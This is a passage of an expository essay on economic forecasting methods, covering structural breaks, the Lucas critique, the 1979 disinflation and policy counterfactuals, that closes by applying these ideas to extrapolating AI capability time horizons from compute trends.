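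However, the latest rate is a less accurate forecast than the average in ordinary years. If growth varies randomly around a fixed average, a forecast based on the latest rate has an error that includes last year's noise as well as next year's. With six years of data, its RMSE is about 31 per cent higher than that of the average. The naive benchmarks in the forecast contests were therefore somewhat less accurate in calm periods, but their errors were smaller after a break.

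Breaks are especially damaging to models with a built-in long-run equilibrium, called equilibrium-correction models. Hendry (2005) warned that when the equilibrium shifts, their forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. Suppose households normally save 10 per cent of their income, and half of any gap between the actual and normal rates closes each year. The normal rate then falls permanently to 4 per cent, so actual saving falls from 10 per cent to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75. A model that still uses a normal rate of 10 per cent predicts 8.5 when saving is at 7, and 7.75 when it is at 5.5. It forecasts a rise each year while saving falls, and misses by 3 points every time. The no-change forecast misses by 1.5 points and then by 0.75.

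Half the gap still closes each year, as the equation assumes, and only its normal rate is wrong. A forecaster can correct for this without knowing what happened, by subtracting the latest miss of 3 points from the next forecast. The forecast made when the rate is 5.5 then becomes 4.75, which is correct. Commercial forecasters did the same when they shifted the constants in their equations.

Hendry gave a similar explanation for the success of forecasting rules based on recent changes. A rule such as "the same change as last year" has no built-in equilibrium, so its forecasts soon recover after a shift. He found that such rules reduce systematic error after a break but add some random error.

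A wrong equation, such as the false household equation in the two-equation economy, need not forecast badly if there is no structural break. Forecast failure is therefore often better evidence that something has changed than that the theory was wrong from the start.

### Errors in forecasting the inputs

Errors in a model's inputs also carry over into its forecasts. In the two-equation economy, a miss of 10 on investment became a miss of 25 on income. If a model has noise with a variance of 1 and one input with a coefficient of 0.5, and the forecaster's errors on that input also have a variance of 1, those errors add 0.25 to the expected squared error. With four such inputs and unrelated errors, they add 1, which doubles the expected squared error. If a recession makes the forecaster miss all four inputs by the same amount, the errors reinforce one another and add 4.

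Whether an input is worth including depends on how well the forecaster can predict it. Suppose an input varies around a stable average with a variance of 1, and its coefficient is again 0.5. Leaving it out gives a squared error of 1.25, and knowing its future value gives 1. If the forecaster assumes the input will stay at its latest value, the squared error is 1.05 when the correlation between one year's value and the next is 0.9. If the correlation is zero, the squared error is 1.5, which is worse than leaving the input out. In both cases, including the input would do better in a conditional test, which supplies the true values.

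Castle and colleagues (2021) simulated forecasts from models with many candidate predictors, some of which had no effect on the outcome, and compared several ways of forecasting the predictors. When a break in the predictors came after the forecast was made, it affected accuracy far more than anything else, and the choice of predictors made almost no difference. Assuming that each predictor would stay at its latest value made forecasts less accurate when there was no break but more accurate just after one.

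These simulations do not always favour the simple model. Just after a shift in the average level of the relevant predictors, an autoregression had a mean squared error of about 50, compared with about 11 for a model that selected its predictors and assumed no change in them. When the irrelevant predictors shifted instead, the autoregression's error was 1.2 and the selected model's was 2.8, while a model that kept every candidate predictor had an error of 5.5. An accidental coefficient of 0.1 does little harm while its variable stays near its average, but it moves the forecast by one point if the variable jumps by 10. Extra predictors therefore help after a break only if they are related to the outcome, and forecasters do not know in advance which ones are.

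### How much a forecast contest can detect

Nobody knows the true model of the real economy, so economists cannot check these explanations against it. Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015), in *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models?*, avoided this problem by simulating an economy. They treated the Smets–Wouters model, with its estimated parameters, as the true model and generated 1,000 artificial histories from it, each 200 quarters long. They then built false versions of the model by raising every other parameter and lowering the rest by the same percentage, which ranged from 1 to 20 per cent.

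Minford and colleagues compared each version of the DSGE model with an unrestricted VAR with one lag in forecasting output growth, inflation and the interest rate. The first forecast used 133 quarters of data, and they re-estimated the VAR and the random shocks in the DSGE model every quarter after that. They combined each model's errors on the three variables and divided the DSGE model's combined error by the VAR's.

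In one history out of twenty, even the true model's combined error four quarters ahead was more than 9 per cent above the VAR's. Minford and colleagues rejected a model when its error exceeded this threshold, so the test rejects the true model 5 per cent of the time. A good test should reject false models much more often. The table gives the percentage of histories in which each test rejected the model.

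| Error in the parameters | Forecasts 4 quarters ahead | Forecasts 8 quarters ahead | In-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true model) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3% | 9.4 | 5.2 | 52.1 |
| 7% | 22.9 | 6.6 | 99.4 |
| 10% | 36.2 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| 15% | 73.8 | 29.5 | 100.0 |
| 20% | 99.8 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

The forecast contests had little power to detect false models, especially at two years. A DSGE model still forecast better than the VAR on average with parameters up to 7 per cent wrong at one year ahead, and up to 15 per cent wrong at two years. For one-year forecasts of output growth alone, the limit was 1 per cent.

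The contests also often failed to identify a good model. Suppose a central bank adopts a DSGE model only if it beats the VAR by a margin that a model with no real advantage would reach one time in twenty. In forecasts one year ahead, even the true model passed this test in only 17 per cent of the simulated histories.

Minford and colleagues think false models go undetected because their shocks offset their errors. In the two-equation economy, suppose an economist believes households spend 0.56 of each extra unit of income, when they actually spend 0.6. With income at 300, her equation predicts consumption of 188, but actual consumption is 200. She treats the missing 12 as a lasting shock and adds it to her later forecasts. If investment then rises from 100 to 104, true income is 310 and she forecasts 309. Without the shock she would have forecast 282.

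### The in-sample test and its limits

Minford and colleagues prefer indirect inference, a test of whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. The economist simulates many histories from the DSGE model, fits the same small VAR to each, and records how much the coefficients vary. She then fits that VAR to the actual data and rejects the model if the actual coefficients are further from the simulated average than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. Inflated shocks make a false model forecast better, but in this test they make the simulated histories less like the real data.

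The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. In Smets and Wouters's own forecast comparison, their model's combined error one year ahead was about 0.8 of the VAR's. Minford and colleagues count this as strong evidence that the model forecasts better, but they also report that the indirect inference test strongly rejected it as a description of the American economy.

These conclusions depend on the simulated model, and a different one could change them, as Minford acknowledged in a summary of the work, though most of the DSGE models in forecast contests have the Smets–Wouters structure. The figures also depend on the set-up. When the benchmark was a VAR with two lags, the one-year contest rejected the model with 15 per cent errors in 25 per cent of histories, compared with 74 per cent in the original simulations. When the productivity shock was permanent, the figure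 was 19 per cent. Minford and colleagues call these results similar to the original ones, which is fair for the general finding of weak power but not for the rejection rates.

*Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015) also supports the general finding. It proves that common tests of equal forecast accuracy amount to tests of simple hypotheses about a model's parameters, which conventional tests can check with greater power. The evidence for indirect inference is less independent, because Minford helped to develop the method. In *Comparing different data descriptors in Indirect Inference tests on DSGE models*, Minford, Wickens and Xu also found that the method's power in small samples can depend on which features of the data the economist chooses to compare.

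The simulations also favour in-sample tests in two ways that a real economy might not. First, the false models had the right equations with wrong parameters, and nobody had adjusted them to fit the data. A real model's builder has usually seen the data and may have revised the model until it passed, the problem Christ warned about. Second, the artificial economy never had a structural break. Only forecasts of later quarters can show whether relations that fitted the past still hold.

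### What a win or a loss is worth

The rejection rates can be used to calculate how much a contest should change an economist's mind. Suppose she thinks her model is equally likely to be true or to have parameters that are 7 per cent wrong. The probability that the model is wrong rises from 50 to 82 per cent if it fails the one-year test, but falls only to 45 per cent if it passes. In a real economy a failure is weaker evidence, because a break or bad input forecasts can also make a true model fail.

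The result of a forecast contest therefore does not prove a structure true or false. The economist who believed in 0.56 missed income by only 1 when investment rose. If the government introduces the 25 per cent tax and leaves the revenue unspent, her equation with its shock gives an income of 228, while the true figure is 218. Her mistake barely affected the ordinary forecast, but it causes an error ten times as large when policy changes.

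## What happened when economic policy changed

The best-known test of Lucas's argument came in the United States between the 1960s and the 1980s, when policymakers let inflation rise and then brought it down.

### The Phillips curve and the disinflation

In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a Phillips curve for the United States. It suggested that stable prices would require unemployment of about 5.5 per cent, and that unemployment of 3 per cent would come with inflation of about 4.5 per cent. They warned that the curve might move over time. These are the official annual averages for some of the years that followed:

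| Year | Consumer price inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1971 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| 1983 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 1987 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

During the 1960s inflation rose as unemployment fell, roughly as the Phillips curve implied. By 1971 unemployment was above the level that was supposed to stabilise prices, yet inflation was still over 4 per cent. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this in the late 1960s, arguing that inflation would stop reducing unemployment once workers came to expect it. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, describes Lucas's critique as a more general restatement of their argument.

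The 1971 figures are stronger evidence for the argument than those from later years because they come before the first oil shock. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and rose steeply again in 1979–80, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment regardless of what people expected.

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its operating procedures and let interest rates rise sharply. Its policy rate averaged more than 16 per cent in 1981. By then most forecasters had added past inflation to their Phillips curves as a stand-in for expected inflation, so their models no longer implied a large permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The models still implied that reducing inflation would require a large loss of output. Arthur Okun surveyed such estimates in 1978 and found that lowering inflation by one point would mean losing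 about 10 per cent of a year's output, with a range from 6 to 18 per cent. Thomas Sargent and other economists who followed Lucas argued that the loss could be small if the public believed that policy had changed.

The actual loss of output was between these predictions. Inflation fell by 6.7 points between 1981 and 1985. If the normal rate of unemployment is 6 per cent, the excess over 1982 to 1985 adds up to 10 points for one year. Using the rule of thumb that a point of unemployment lowers output by 2 per cent, the loss was about 3 per cent of a year's output for each point of inflation. That is far above zero but well below Okun's range, although the fall in oil prices and the rise of the dollar also lowered inflation. Defenders of Sargent's view could reply that the public did not believe the Federal Reserve at first, since investors still demanded more than 12 per cent on ten-year government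 bonds in 1984, when inflation was about 4 per cent.

The episode supports Lucas's claim that a fitted trade-off can disappear when policymakers rely on it. It gives less support to the claim that only a model with explicit, forward-looking expectations could have handled the change. A simple inflation equation can allow for Friedman and Phelps's argument if its coefficients on past inflation sum to 1, because inflation then keeps rising as long as output stays above normal. A sum below 1 implies a permanent trade-off. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) estimated such an equation on data from 1966 to 1997, and its four coefficients on past inflation sum to 0.98.

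### How much the Federal Reserve changed

Testing the Lucas critique requires an actual change in policy, and economists usually look for one in the rule that best describes how the Federal Reserve sets its interest rate. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) reports John Taylor's estimates that the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.81 points for each one-point rise in inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. If inflation rose by 4 points, the interest rate would rise by 3.2 points under the earlier rule and 6.1 points under the later one, so borrowing would become cheaper after allowing for inflation in the first case and more expensive in the second.

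Even a change of this size is hard to confirm statistically. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted a similar rule to data up to the third quarter of 1979 and used it to predict interest rates afterwards, giving it the actual values of inflation and output. Its RMSE rose from 0.77 to 1.85 points. One test found a break in 1979 at the 5 or 10 per cent level, depending on the form of the rule, and another found none. Neither test found a break when Estrella and Fuhrer did not specify the date in advance. They assumed a break in 1979 partly because they knew what had happened at the Federal Reserve.

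### Tests of whether fitted relations shifted

Economists usually test the Lucas critique by checking for super exogeneity, which means that a fitted relation stays the same even when the process generating its inputs changes. They find dates when that process changed, such as when a central bank began to set interest rates differently, and check whether the relation's coefficients changed at those dates. If the coefficients stayed the same, the effect Lucas described was absent or too small to detect.

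Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also applied the super exogeneity test to the demand for money in the United Kingdom and concluded that the data refuted the critique there, as numerous other studies had found for other relations. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) combined the results of earlier tests statistically and found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications. That conclusion depends on a judgement about which specifications are questionable.

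Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super exogeneity test to data from an artificial economy in which people plan ahead. He confirmed that policy changes had sizeable effects on fitted relations in this economy, but the test failed to detect these effects in samples as short as those economists have. Ericsson and Irons could therefore have found no evidence for the critique because the test is weak.

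Rudebusch agreed that tests would miss the effects but disagreed about how large the effects were. He objected that Lindé's model poorly described how economies move over time, and that its policy rules used the money supply instead of the interest rate. He ran a similar experiment with equations estimated on American data, and asked why simple backward-looking models had seemed so stable when estimates of the policy rule had not.

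### Rudebusch's artificial economies

In Rudebusch's model, output depends on past output, expected output and the interest rate after inflation, while inflation depends on past inflation, expected inflation and output. He varied the weight on expectations from zero to an implausibly high value. In a simplified version of the model, he derived formulas showing how the fitted coefficients depend on the central bank's responses to inflation and output. If the central bank's response to a point of inflation rises from 1.1 to 2.5 points and its response to a point of output rises from 0.5 to 1, the coefficient on last period's output falls from 0.87 to 0.79 with a fairly high weight on expectations, and from 0.65 to 0.37 with the most extreme weights. The critique holds in both cases, but a forecaster could easily overlook the smaller change.

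Rudebusch then generated 5,000 artificial histories for each combination of model and policy change. Each history covered 240 quarters, with one estimated Federal Reserve rule in the first half and another in the second. He fitted a backward-looking model to each history and tested whether its coefficients shifted at the midpoint. He set the test to reject stability 5 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. Across the forward-looking models, where the coefficients had shifted, the median rejection rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent.

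At these rates, the earlier tests could establish little. If an economist thinks Lucas's effects are equally likely to be present or absent, a test that finds no shift lowers the probability that they are present from 50 to 49.7 per cent at the median rate, and only to 47 per cent at the highest.

However, Rudebusch also found that the shifts were small in economic terms. The fitted models implied similar responses of output and inflation to shocks, whichever policy rule had produced the data. In his three forward-looking models, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation varied by at most 0.18 across the policy rules. Making the economy more sensitive to interest rates changed the results markedly, because each change in the policy rule then had a larger effect on the rest of the economy.

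Rudebusch's design left out some of the most important features of 1979. Taylor's early rule, with a response of 0.81, makes the simulated economy unstable, so Rudebusch raised the response to 1.1 and raised the later rule's from 1.53 to 2.1. He also ignored any change in the inflation rate the Federal Reserve was aiming for. Such a change would shift the constants in the fitted equations, which he acknowledged is an obvious case of the critique. The simulations are therefore good evidence about changes in how strongly a central bank reacts to events, but weaker evidence about a decision to end high inflation.

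The Great Moderation began at about the same time as the policy change, which makes tests on actual data harder to interpret. According to *Assessing Changes in the Monetary Transmission Mechanism* (2002), the standard deviation of American output growth was 30 per cent lower from 1980 to 2001 than in the two preceding decades, and that of inflation was over 40 per cent lower. The usual test for a shift in coefficients assumes that shocks were equally large before and after the date being tested, and it can give the wrong answer when they were not.

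### Whether forward-looking models were more stable

Lucas's remedy was to model expectations and decisions explicitly. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) pointed out that such a model can also break down when policy changes, because it may be wrong about people's aims, their constraints, or how they form expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer therefore proposed testing forward-looking and backward-looking models in the same way.

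Estrella and Fuhrer first compared how well each kind of model fitted the data from 1966 to 1997. A backward-looking equation explained 81 per cent of the variation in inflation, while the forward-looking Phillips curve, in which current inflation depends on expected inflation and output, explained none. For output, the backward-looking equation explained 90 per cent of the variation and the forward-looking one none. Estrella and Fuhrer cautioned that this measure is not entirely suitable for the method they used to estimate the forward-looking equations, but the gap is very large. They also found that some forward-looking models may be less stable than the backward-looking ones when monetary policy changes.

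Estrella and Fuhrer's results are direct evidence against assuming that a model is safe for policy analysis because its builder derived it from households' and firms' decisions. The results don't show that forward-looking behaviour is unimportant, since the tests covered particular equations, and DSGE models such as Smets and Wouters' fit the data better by adding many costs and delays. Estrella and Fuhrer also acknowledged that a model that remained stable through past changes may still fail after a larger one, and that failing to reject stability does not establish it.

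### Modest interventions

In 1982 Sims gave a different reason why fitted models might still work after policy changes. He argued that Lucas's example of a permanent, unexpected change of rule was unrealistic, because people know that policymakers come and go and sometimes change their minds, and so allow for a range of possible policies. An apparent change of rule may be one of the policies they already allowed for, in which case they have little reason to behave differently.

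Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, turned this argument into a measure that a central bank could use. They separated the effects of a policy move into direct effects and expectations-formation effects. The direct effects are what a fitted model predicts when people's beliefs about the policy regime stay the same. The expectations-formation effects, which Lucas emphasised, come from people changing those beliefs. A VAR captures only the direct effects.

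Leeper and Zha's modesty statistic is the direct effect of a planned policy move divided by the standard deviation of the effects that policy surprises normally have over the same horizon. If its absolute value is near or above 2, the move would look unusual to people who believe the current policy regime still holds, and the VAR's forecast may be unreliable.

Suppose a typical surprise in the interest rate is one point, and that it lowers output by 0.1 per cent in the same quarter and by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 per cent in the next three. The combined effect of four quarters of surprises then has a standard deviation of 0.55 per cent, the square root of 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04. Four one-point surprises in the same direction lower output by 1 per cent in the last quarter, which gives a statistic of 1.8. A single two-point surprise lowers output by at most 0.8 per cent, which gives 1.5. A series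 of ordinary moves in the same direction can therefore look more unusual than one large move.

Leeper and Zha tested the idea in an artificial economy where money growth switches at random between a low and a high regime. People cannot observe the regime, so they infer it from recent money growth. The table shows the effects of several kinds of monetary expansion on output after four years, measured in standard deviations.

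| Expansion | Average money growth in the two regimes | Modesty statistic | Expectations effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, for four years | 3% and 13% | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Half as large, for four years | 3% and 13% | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Very large, for four months | 3% and 13% | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Small, for four years | 6.4% and 9.4% | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, people who were 98 per cent sure of the low regime at the start gave it only a 4 per cent chance by the end, and their reaction cancelled the gain in output. The brief expansion, which had the same total size, convinced people for a while that the regime had changed, but they returned to their earlier belief once it stopped. In the last case, Leeper and Zha based the regimes loosely on American data and found almost no expectations effect. The statistic still gave a warning, because it cannot reflect whether there is another regime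 worth switching to.

They then applied the measure to a VAR of the American economy. Keeping the Federal Reserve's interest rate at its September 1990 level of 8.2 per cent for four years would have given a statistic of −7.1 for output, so the VAR was a poor guide to that policy. Raising the rate to about 8.7 per cent in October and 8.95 per cent for the next three months gave only −0.7. This second policy was modest, but it changed the VAR's forecasts considerably. The VAR put the chance of a recession in 1991 at 53 per cent under the tighter policy and 27 per cent under the rates the Federal Reserve actually chose. The chance of inflation staying below 5.5 per cent in both 1992 and 1993 was 57 per cent under the tighter policy and 36 per cent under the actual rates.

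Inflation fell to 3 per cent by 1992 without the tighter policy. The VAR had given this outcome a fairly low probability. A low modesty statistic means only that changed expectations should not make a forecast wrong, and the forecast can still be wrong for other reasons. Leeper and Zha estimated their VAR on data from 1959 to 1998, so their estimate of the size of a normal policy surprise reflects the turbulent years around 1980. That may make later policy moves look more modest than they would against a calmer period.

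Leeper later told the Richmond Fed that some economists responded to Lucas by deciding that VARs were useless for policy analysis, while others took their new models as permission to fine-tune the economy. He preferred to ask which parts of a model remain trustworthy after a particular intervention. This seems the most useful way to read the evidence. A fitted model can usually handle the small, reversible changes that central banks consider at most meetings, but Volcker's change was neither small nor reversible.

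### Structural parameters that drift

A DSGE model is supposed to remain reliable after larger changes because its parameters describe preferences, technology and the costs of adjusting prices. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested this in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007). They estimated a medium-sized DSGE model on American data, let its parameters drift over time, and assumed that people in the model knew the parameters might drift. The central bank's responses drifted, as expected, but so did the parameters that describe how often firms and households reset prices and wages, which moved together with inflation.

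A simple explanation for this pattern is that firms have more reason to reset their prices when inflation is high. A firm that leaves its price unchanged for a year falls 2 per cent behind its competitors when inflation is 2 per cent, and 10 per cent behind when inflation is 10 per cent. Smets and Wouters' model treats the share of firms that reconsider their prices each quarter as fixed, but firms choose how often to reconsider, and they choose differently when a central bank ends high inflation. Lucas's objection to the household spending equation therefore applies to this assumption too.

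Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide (2013) found another source of instability in these models, which is that they use one household to represent many. They simulated an economy whose households had different earnings and savings, could not fully insure themselves against bad luck, and chose either to work or not. They then estimated a standard model with a single representative household on data simulated under several tax and spending policies. The model's estimated preference and technology parameters changed with the policy, although every household's own preferences stayed the same. The resulting errors in the model's policy predictions were large compared with its estimated uncertainty.

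The representative household's willingness to work partly reflects how many people are close to taking or leaving a job, and a new tax changes that number. A parameter with a sensible economic meaning can therefore still change with policy, as a reduced-form coefficient can. DSGE models can still be useful for policy, because a parameter may drift slowly or matter little for the question at hand. But economists have to show that a parameter is stable.

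### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

If the parameters of structural models drift and fitted models don't account for changes in expectations, economists might try to measure the effects of expectations directly. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed that this can work for a broad class of models. Economists can use the estimated effects of past policy surprises to predict what would happen under a different policy rule, without knowing the model's equations or the old rule.

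Central banks sometimes depart from their usual behaviour, either by changing the interest rate now (a contemporaneous shock) or by announcing now that it will be different later (a news shock). McKay and Wolf propose combining both kinds of shock so that the interest rate follows the new rule today and people expect it to keep doing so.

Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 4.2 points this year and 1.8 points next year, and the central bank raises its interest rate by one point for each point of inflation. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had raised the rate by two points for each point of inflation. She has used past surprises to estimate the effects of two rate changes. The table gives each effect in points. Its last row is the original outcome, plus twice the effect of the first change, plus the effect of the second.

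| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| One-point rise this year only | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| One-point rise next year, announced now | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Combination | 6.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

In the combination, the interest rate is twice inflation in both years, so the new rule holds. The economist found the weights of 2 and 1 by solving two equations, one for each year. If the central bank had adopted the new rule, households and firms would have expected these same interest rates and made the same decisions, so inflation would have been 3.1 points higher this year instead of 4.2.

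An earlier method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only the first kind of shock. It adds a surprise rise this year and another next year so that the rule holds in both years. In this example, that gives inflation of 3.3 this year. This is wrong because people this year do not expect next year's rise, but under the new rule they would. The difference between 3.3 and 3.1 is the error Lucas warned about.

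The general argument is short. Let x be the path of inflation, z the path of the interest rate, e the effect of the oil shock at unchanged interest rates, and v the policy surprises. A simplified version of the model is

x = Pz + e

z = Rx + v.

The first equation describes households and firms, and P is the effect on inflation of every possible path of interest rates. The second is the old rule. The method depends on the assumption that P does not depend on R, which means people care about the path of interest rates and not about why the central bank chose it. The economist estimates P from past surprises. A new rule replaces R with another value, and the first equation still holds. If the two equations then have only one solution, the combination of shocks that satisfies both must produce the outcome under the new rule.

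McKay and Wolf's class of models includes the Smets–Wouters model and newer ones with many kinds of household. It excludes models in which people use policy to infer something that the central bank knows and they don't. In those, the rule affects how people interpret each move, so P depends on R. Lucas's account of the Phillips curve, in which producers cannot tell a rise in demand from a rise in all prices, has the same problem. The method also assumes that effects are proportional to the size of a policy change. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend it for comparing ways of stabilising the economy but advise against using it for a change in the inflation target, so it would not have suited the disinflation after 1979.

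### Evidence in practice

The method needs the effects of announcements about interest rates at every future date, but economists have reliable estimates for only a few kinds of surprise. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. They use two series of American monetary surprises, one that moves interest rates briefly and another that moves them more gradually.

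They used these to ask how the economy would have responded to a shock to the cost of investment goods if the Federal Reserve had followed other rules. They could closely approximate a standard Taylor rule and a target for total spending in current dollars. A central bank trying to keep output at its normal level would have cut interest rates much further than the Federal Reserve did. This would have stabilised output after about two quarters but kept inflation higher for a long time. They could not approximate a fixed interest rate, because rates still fell too much under every combination of their policy shocks. The method worked well partly because the investment shock was short-lived. A longer-lasting shock would require evidence on longer-lasting policy changes.

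The method also depends on identifying the shocks correctly. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, accepted the theory but argued that economists cannot recover the effects of news shocks from data that the model generates, because a model with news shocks has more shocks than observed variables. The objection is strongest when the economist tries to extract the shocks from the same few series. McKay and Wolf instead use outside evidence, such as surprises that earlier researchers identified from the Federal Reserve's records and from financial markets, so their results depend on the quality of that evidence.

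*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) calls the assumption about P a scope condition, not a resolution of the Lucas critique. Without it, or some other economic restriction, there is no justification for applying effects estimated under one policy regime to another. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) follows McKay and Wolf in having every policy shock arrive in the first period, so one announcement shifts the expected interest rate at all later dates. It adds that a forecast conditional on such shocks does not itself need the assumption about P.

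An economist using this method therefore needs less theory than a DSGE modeller. She can leave out how often firms reset prices and how patiently households save, the parameters that drifted. She still has to assume that people respond only to the expected path of policy, and that they responded in the same way throughout the years her estimates come from.

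## Compute-chain models and direct extrapolation in AI

McKay and Wolf can separate the effect of interest rates from other influences because central banks sometimes surprise people. AI forecasters have had few comparable surprises. Since 2019, computing power, research staff and measured capability have mostly risen together, so extrapolating capability directly gives much the same forecast as extrapolating its supposed causes. The two methods disagree only when one of those causes departs from its trend.

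### METR's trend line

METR's forecast of the time horizon is the best-known direct extrapolation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted the equation

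p = σ(s(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the system's time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the bracket is zero, so the system succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at a success rate of 80 per cent were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent.

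They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using the leading models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240. Extending the line gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029.

The definition of a horizon is open to dispute. METR (2026) notes that a different way of averaging the human times would raise horizons by about 25 per cent, and that engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster than the people it timed. It also warns that a 50 per cent horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate shorter tasks to AI, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. But an error that raises every horizon by the same proportion has little effect on the forecast date. At the fitted rate, a 25 per cent error moves the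 date by about two months, and a tenfold error by just under two years.

Errors in the slope matter more. A 5-hour horizon would reach 340 hours in four years if it doubled every 240 days, and about 2,200 if it doubled every 166 days. The choice of period used to estimate the trend matters even more. For models released in 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days, which would give almost 6,000 hours. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this recent trend because it rested on so few models.

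The straight-line trend also appears beyond METR's tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale without using dates, and the leading models still improved along a roughly straight line. Converted into time horizons, its trend reaches 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Neither exercise shows which stretch of the past to extend. The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a reason to distrust the recent stretch. Developers had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can check, until it used almost as much computing power as the earlier stage of training. Once it catches up, that source of extra growth ends, and the post estimates that the lasting effect will be to bring the old trend forward by less than a year. In forecasting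 terms, this is a one-time shift in level that looks like a change of slope while it is happening. The estimate comes from reasoning about inputs, which the trend line leaves out.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues put the inputs into equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute that developers use to train a model, E the compute they use for research experiments, and A the efficiency of their algorithms. The horizon depends on effective compute, the product of A and C:

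Y = F(AC).

Write g for the yearly growth rate of each variable, in logarithms, and γ for the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Then

g(Y) = γ(g(C) + g(A)).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so doubling effective compute raises the horizon by 37 per cent.

For algorithms they borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced to describe how research produces economic growth:

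dA/dt = kA^(1−β)E^λ.

The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives

g(A) = kE^λ / A^β.

If experimental compute grows steadily, the top of this fraction grows at the rate λg(E) and the bottom at βg(A). When the top grows faster, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes the bottom grow faster too. The growth rate settles where the two are equal, at

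g(A) = (λ/β)g(E).

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it gets halfway there within months at current growth rates, so they ignore the transition.

They also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of all research and development compute, R. Both then grow at the rate g(R), and substitution gives

g(Y) = γ(1 + λ/β)g(R).

If γ and λ/β are constant, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that γ has been constant. A constant γ means that F is a power law, and they assume that it will remain one.

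The forecast itself uses very little of this. Since past growth rates already reveal the whole coefficient γ(1 + λ/β), the forecaster needs only

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

This is a reduced form in the strict sense, because Whitfill and colleagues derived it from separate relations and can say which of those relations would have to change for it to fail.

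The model leaves out feedback from AI to research. If AI systems could improve algorithms without more compute, progress might accelerate by itself, a possibility forecasters call a software-only singularity. The equation for A rules this out because experiments are its only input. The model therefore applies only while compute, rather than the supply of human or AI researchers, limits research.

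### The Llama and Qwen comparison

Whitfill and colleagues inferred a constant γ from steady growth, so they needed separate evidence to confirm it. They looked to Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes that share nearly the same training methods. Within a family, A is roughly fixed and C varies, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

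Each of their 30 data points gave one model's horizon according to one benchmark. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. After allowing each family and benchmark its own average, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation.

The relation flattened for the largest models. Every Llama 3.1 model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, was trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Developers of leading models have probably increased data more nearly in proportion to model size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. The shared slope then explained 94.9 per cent.

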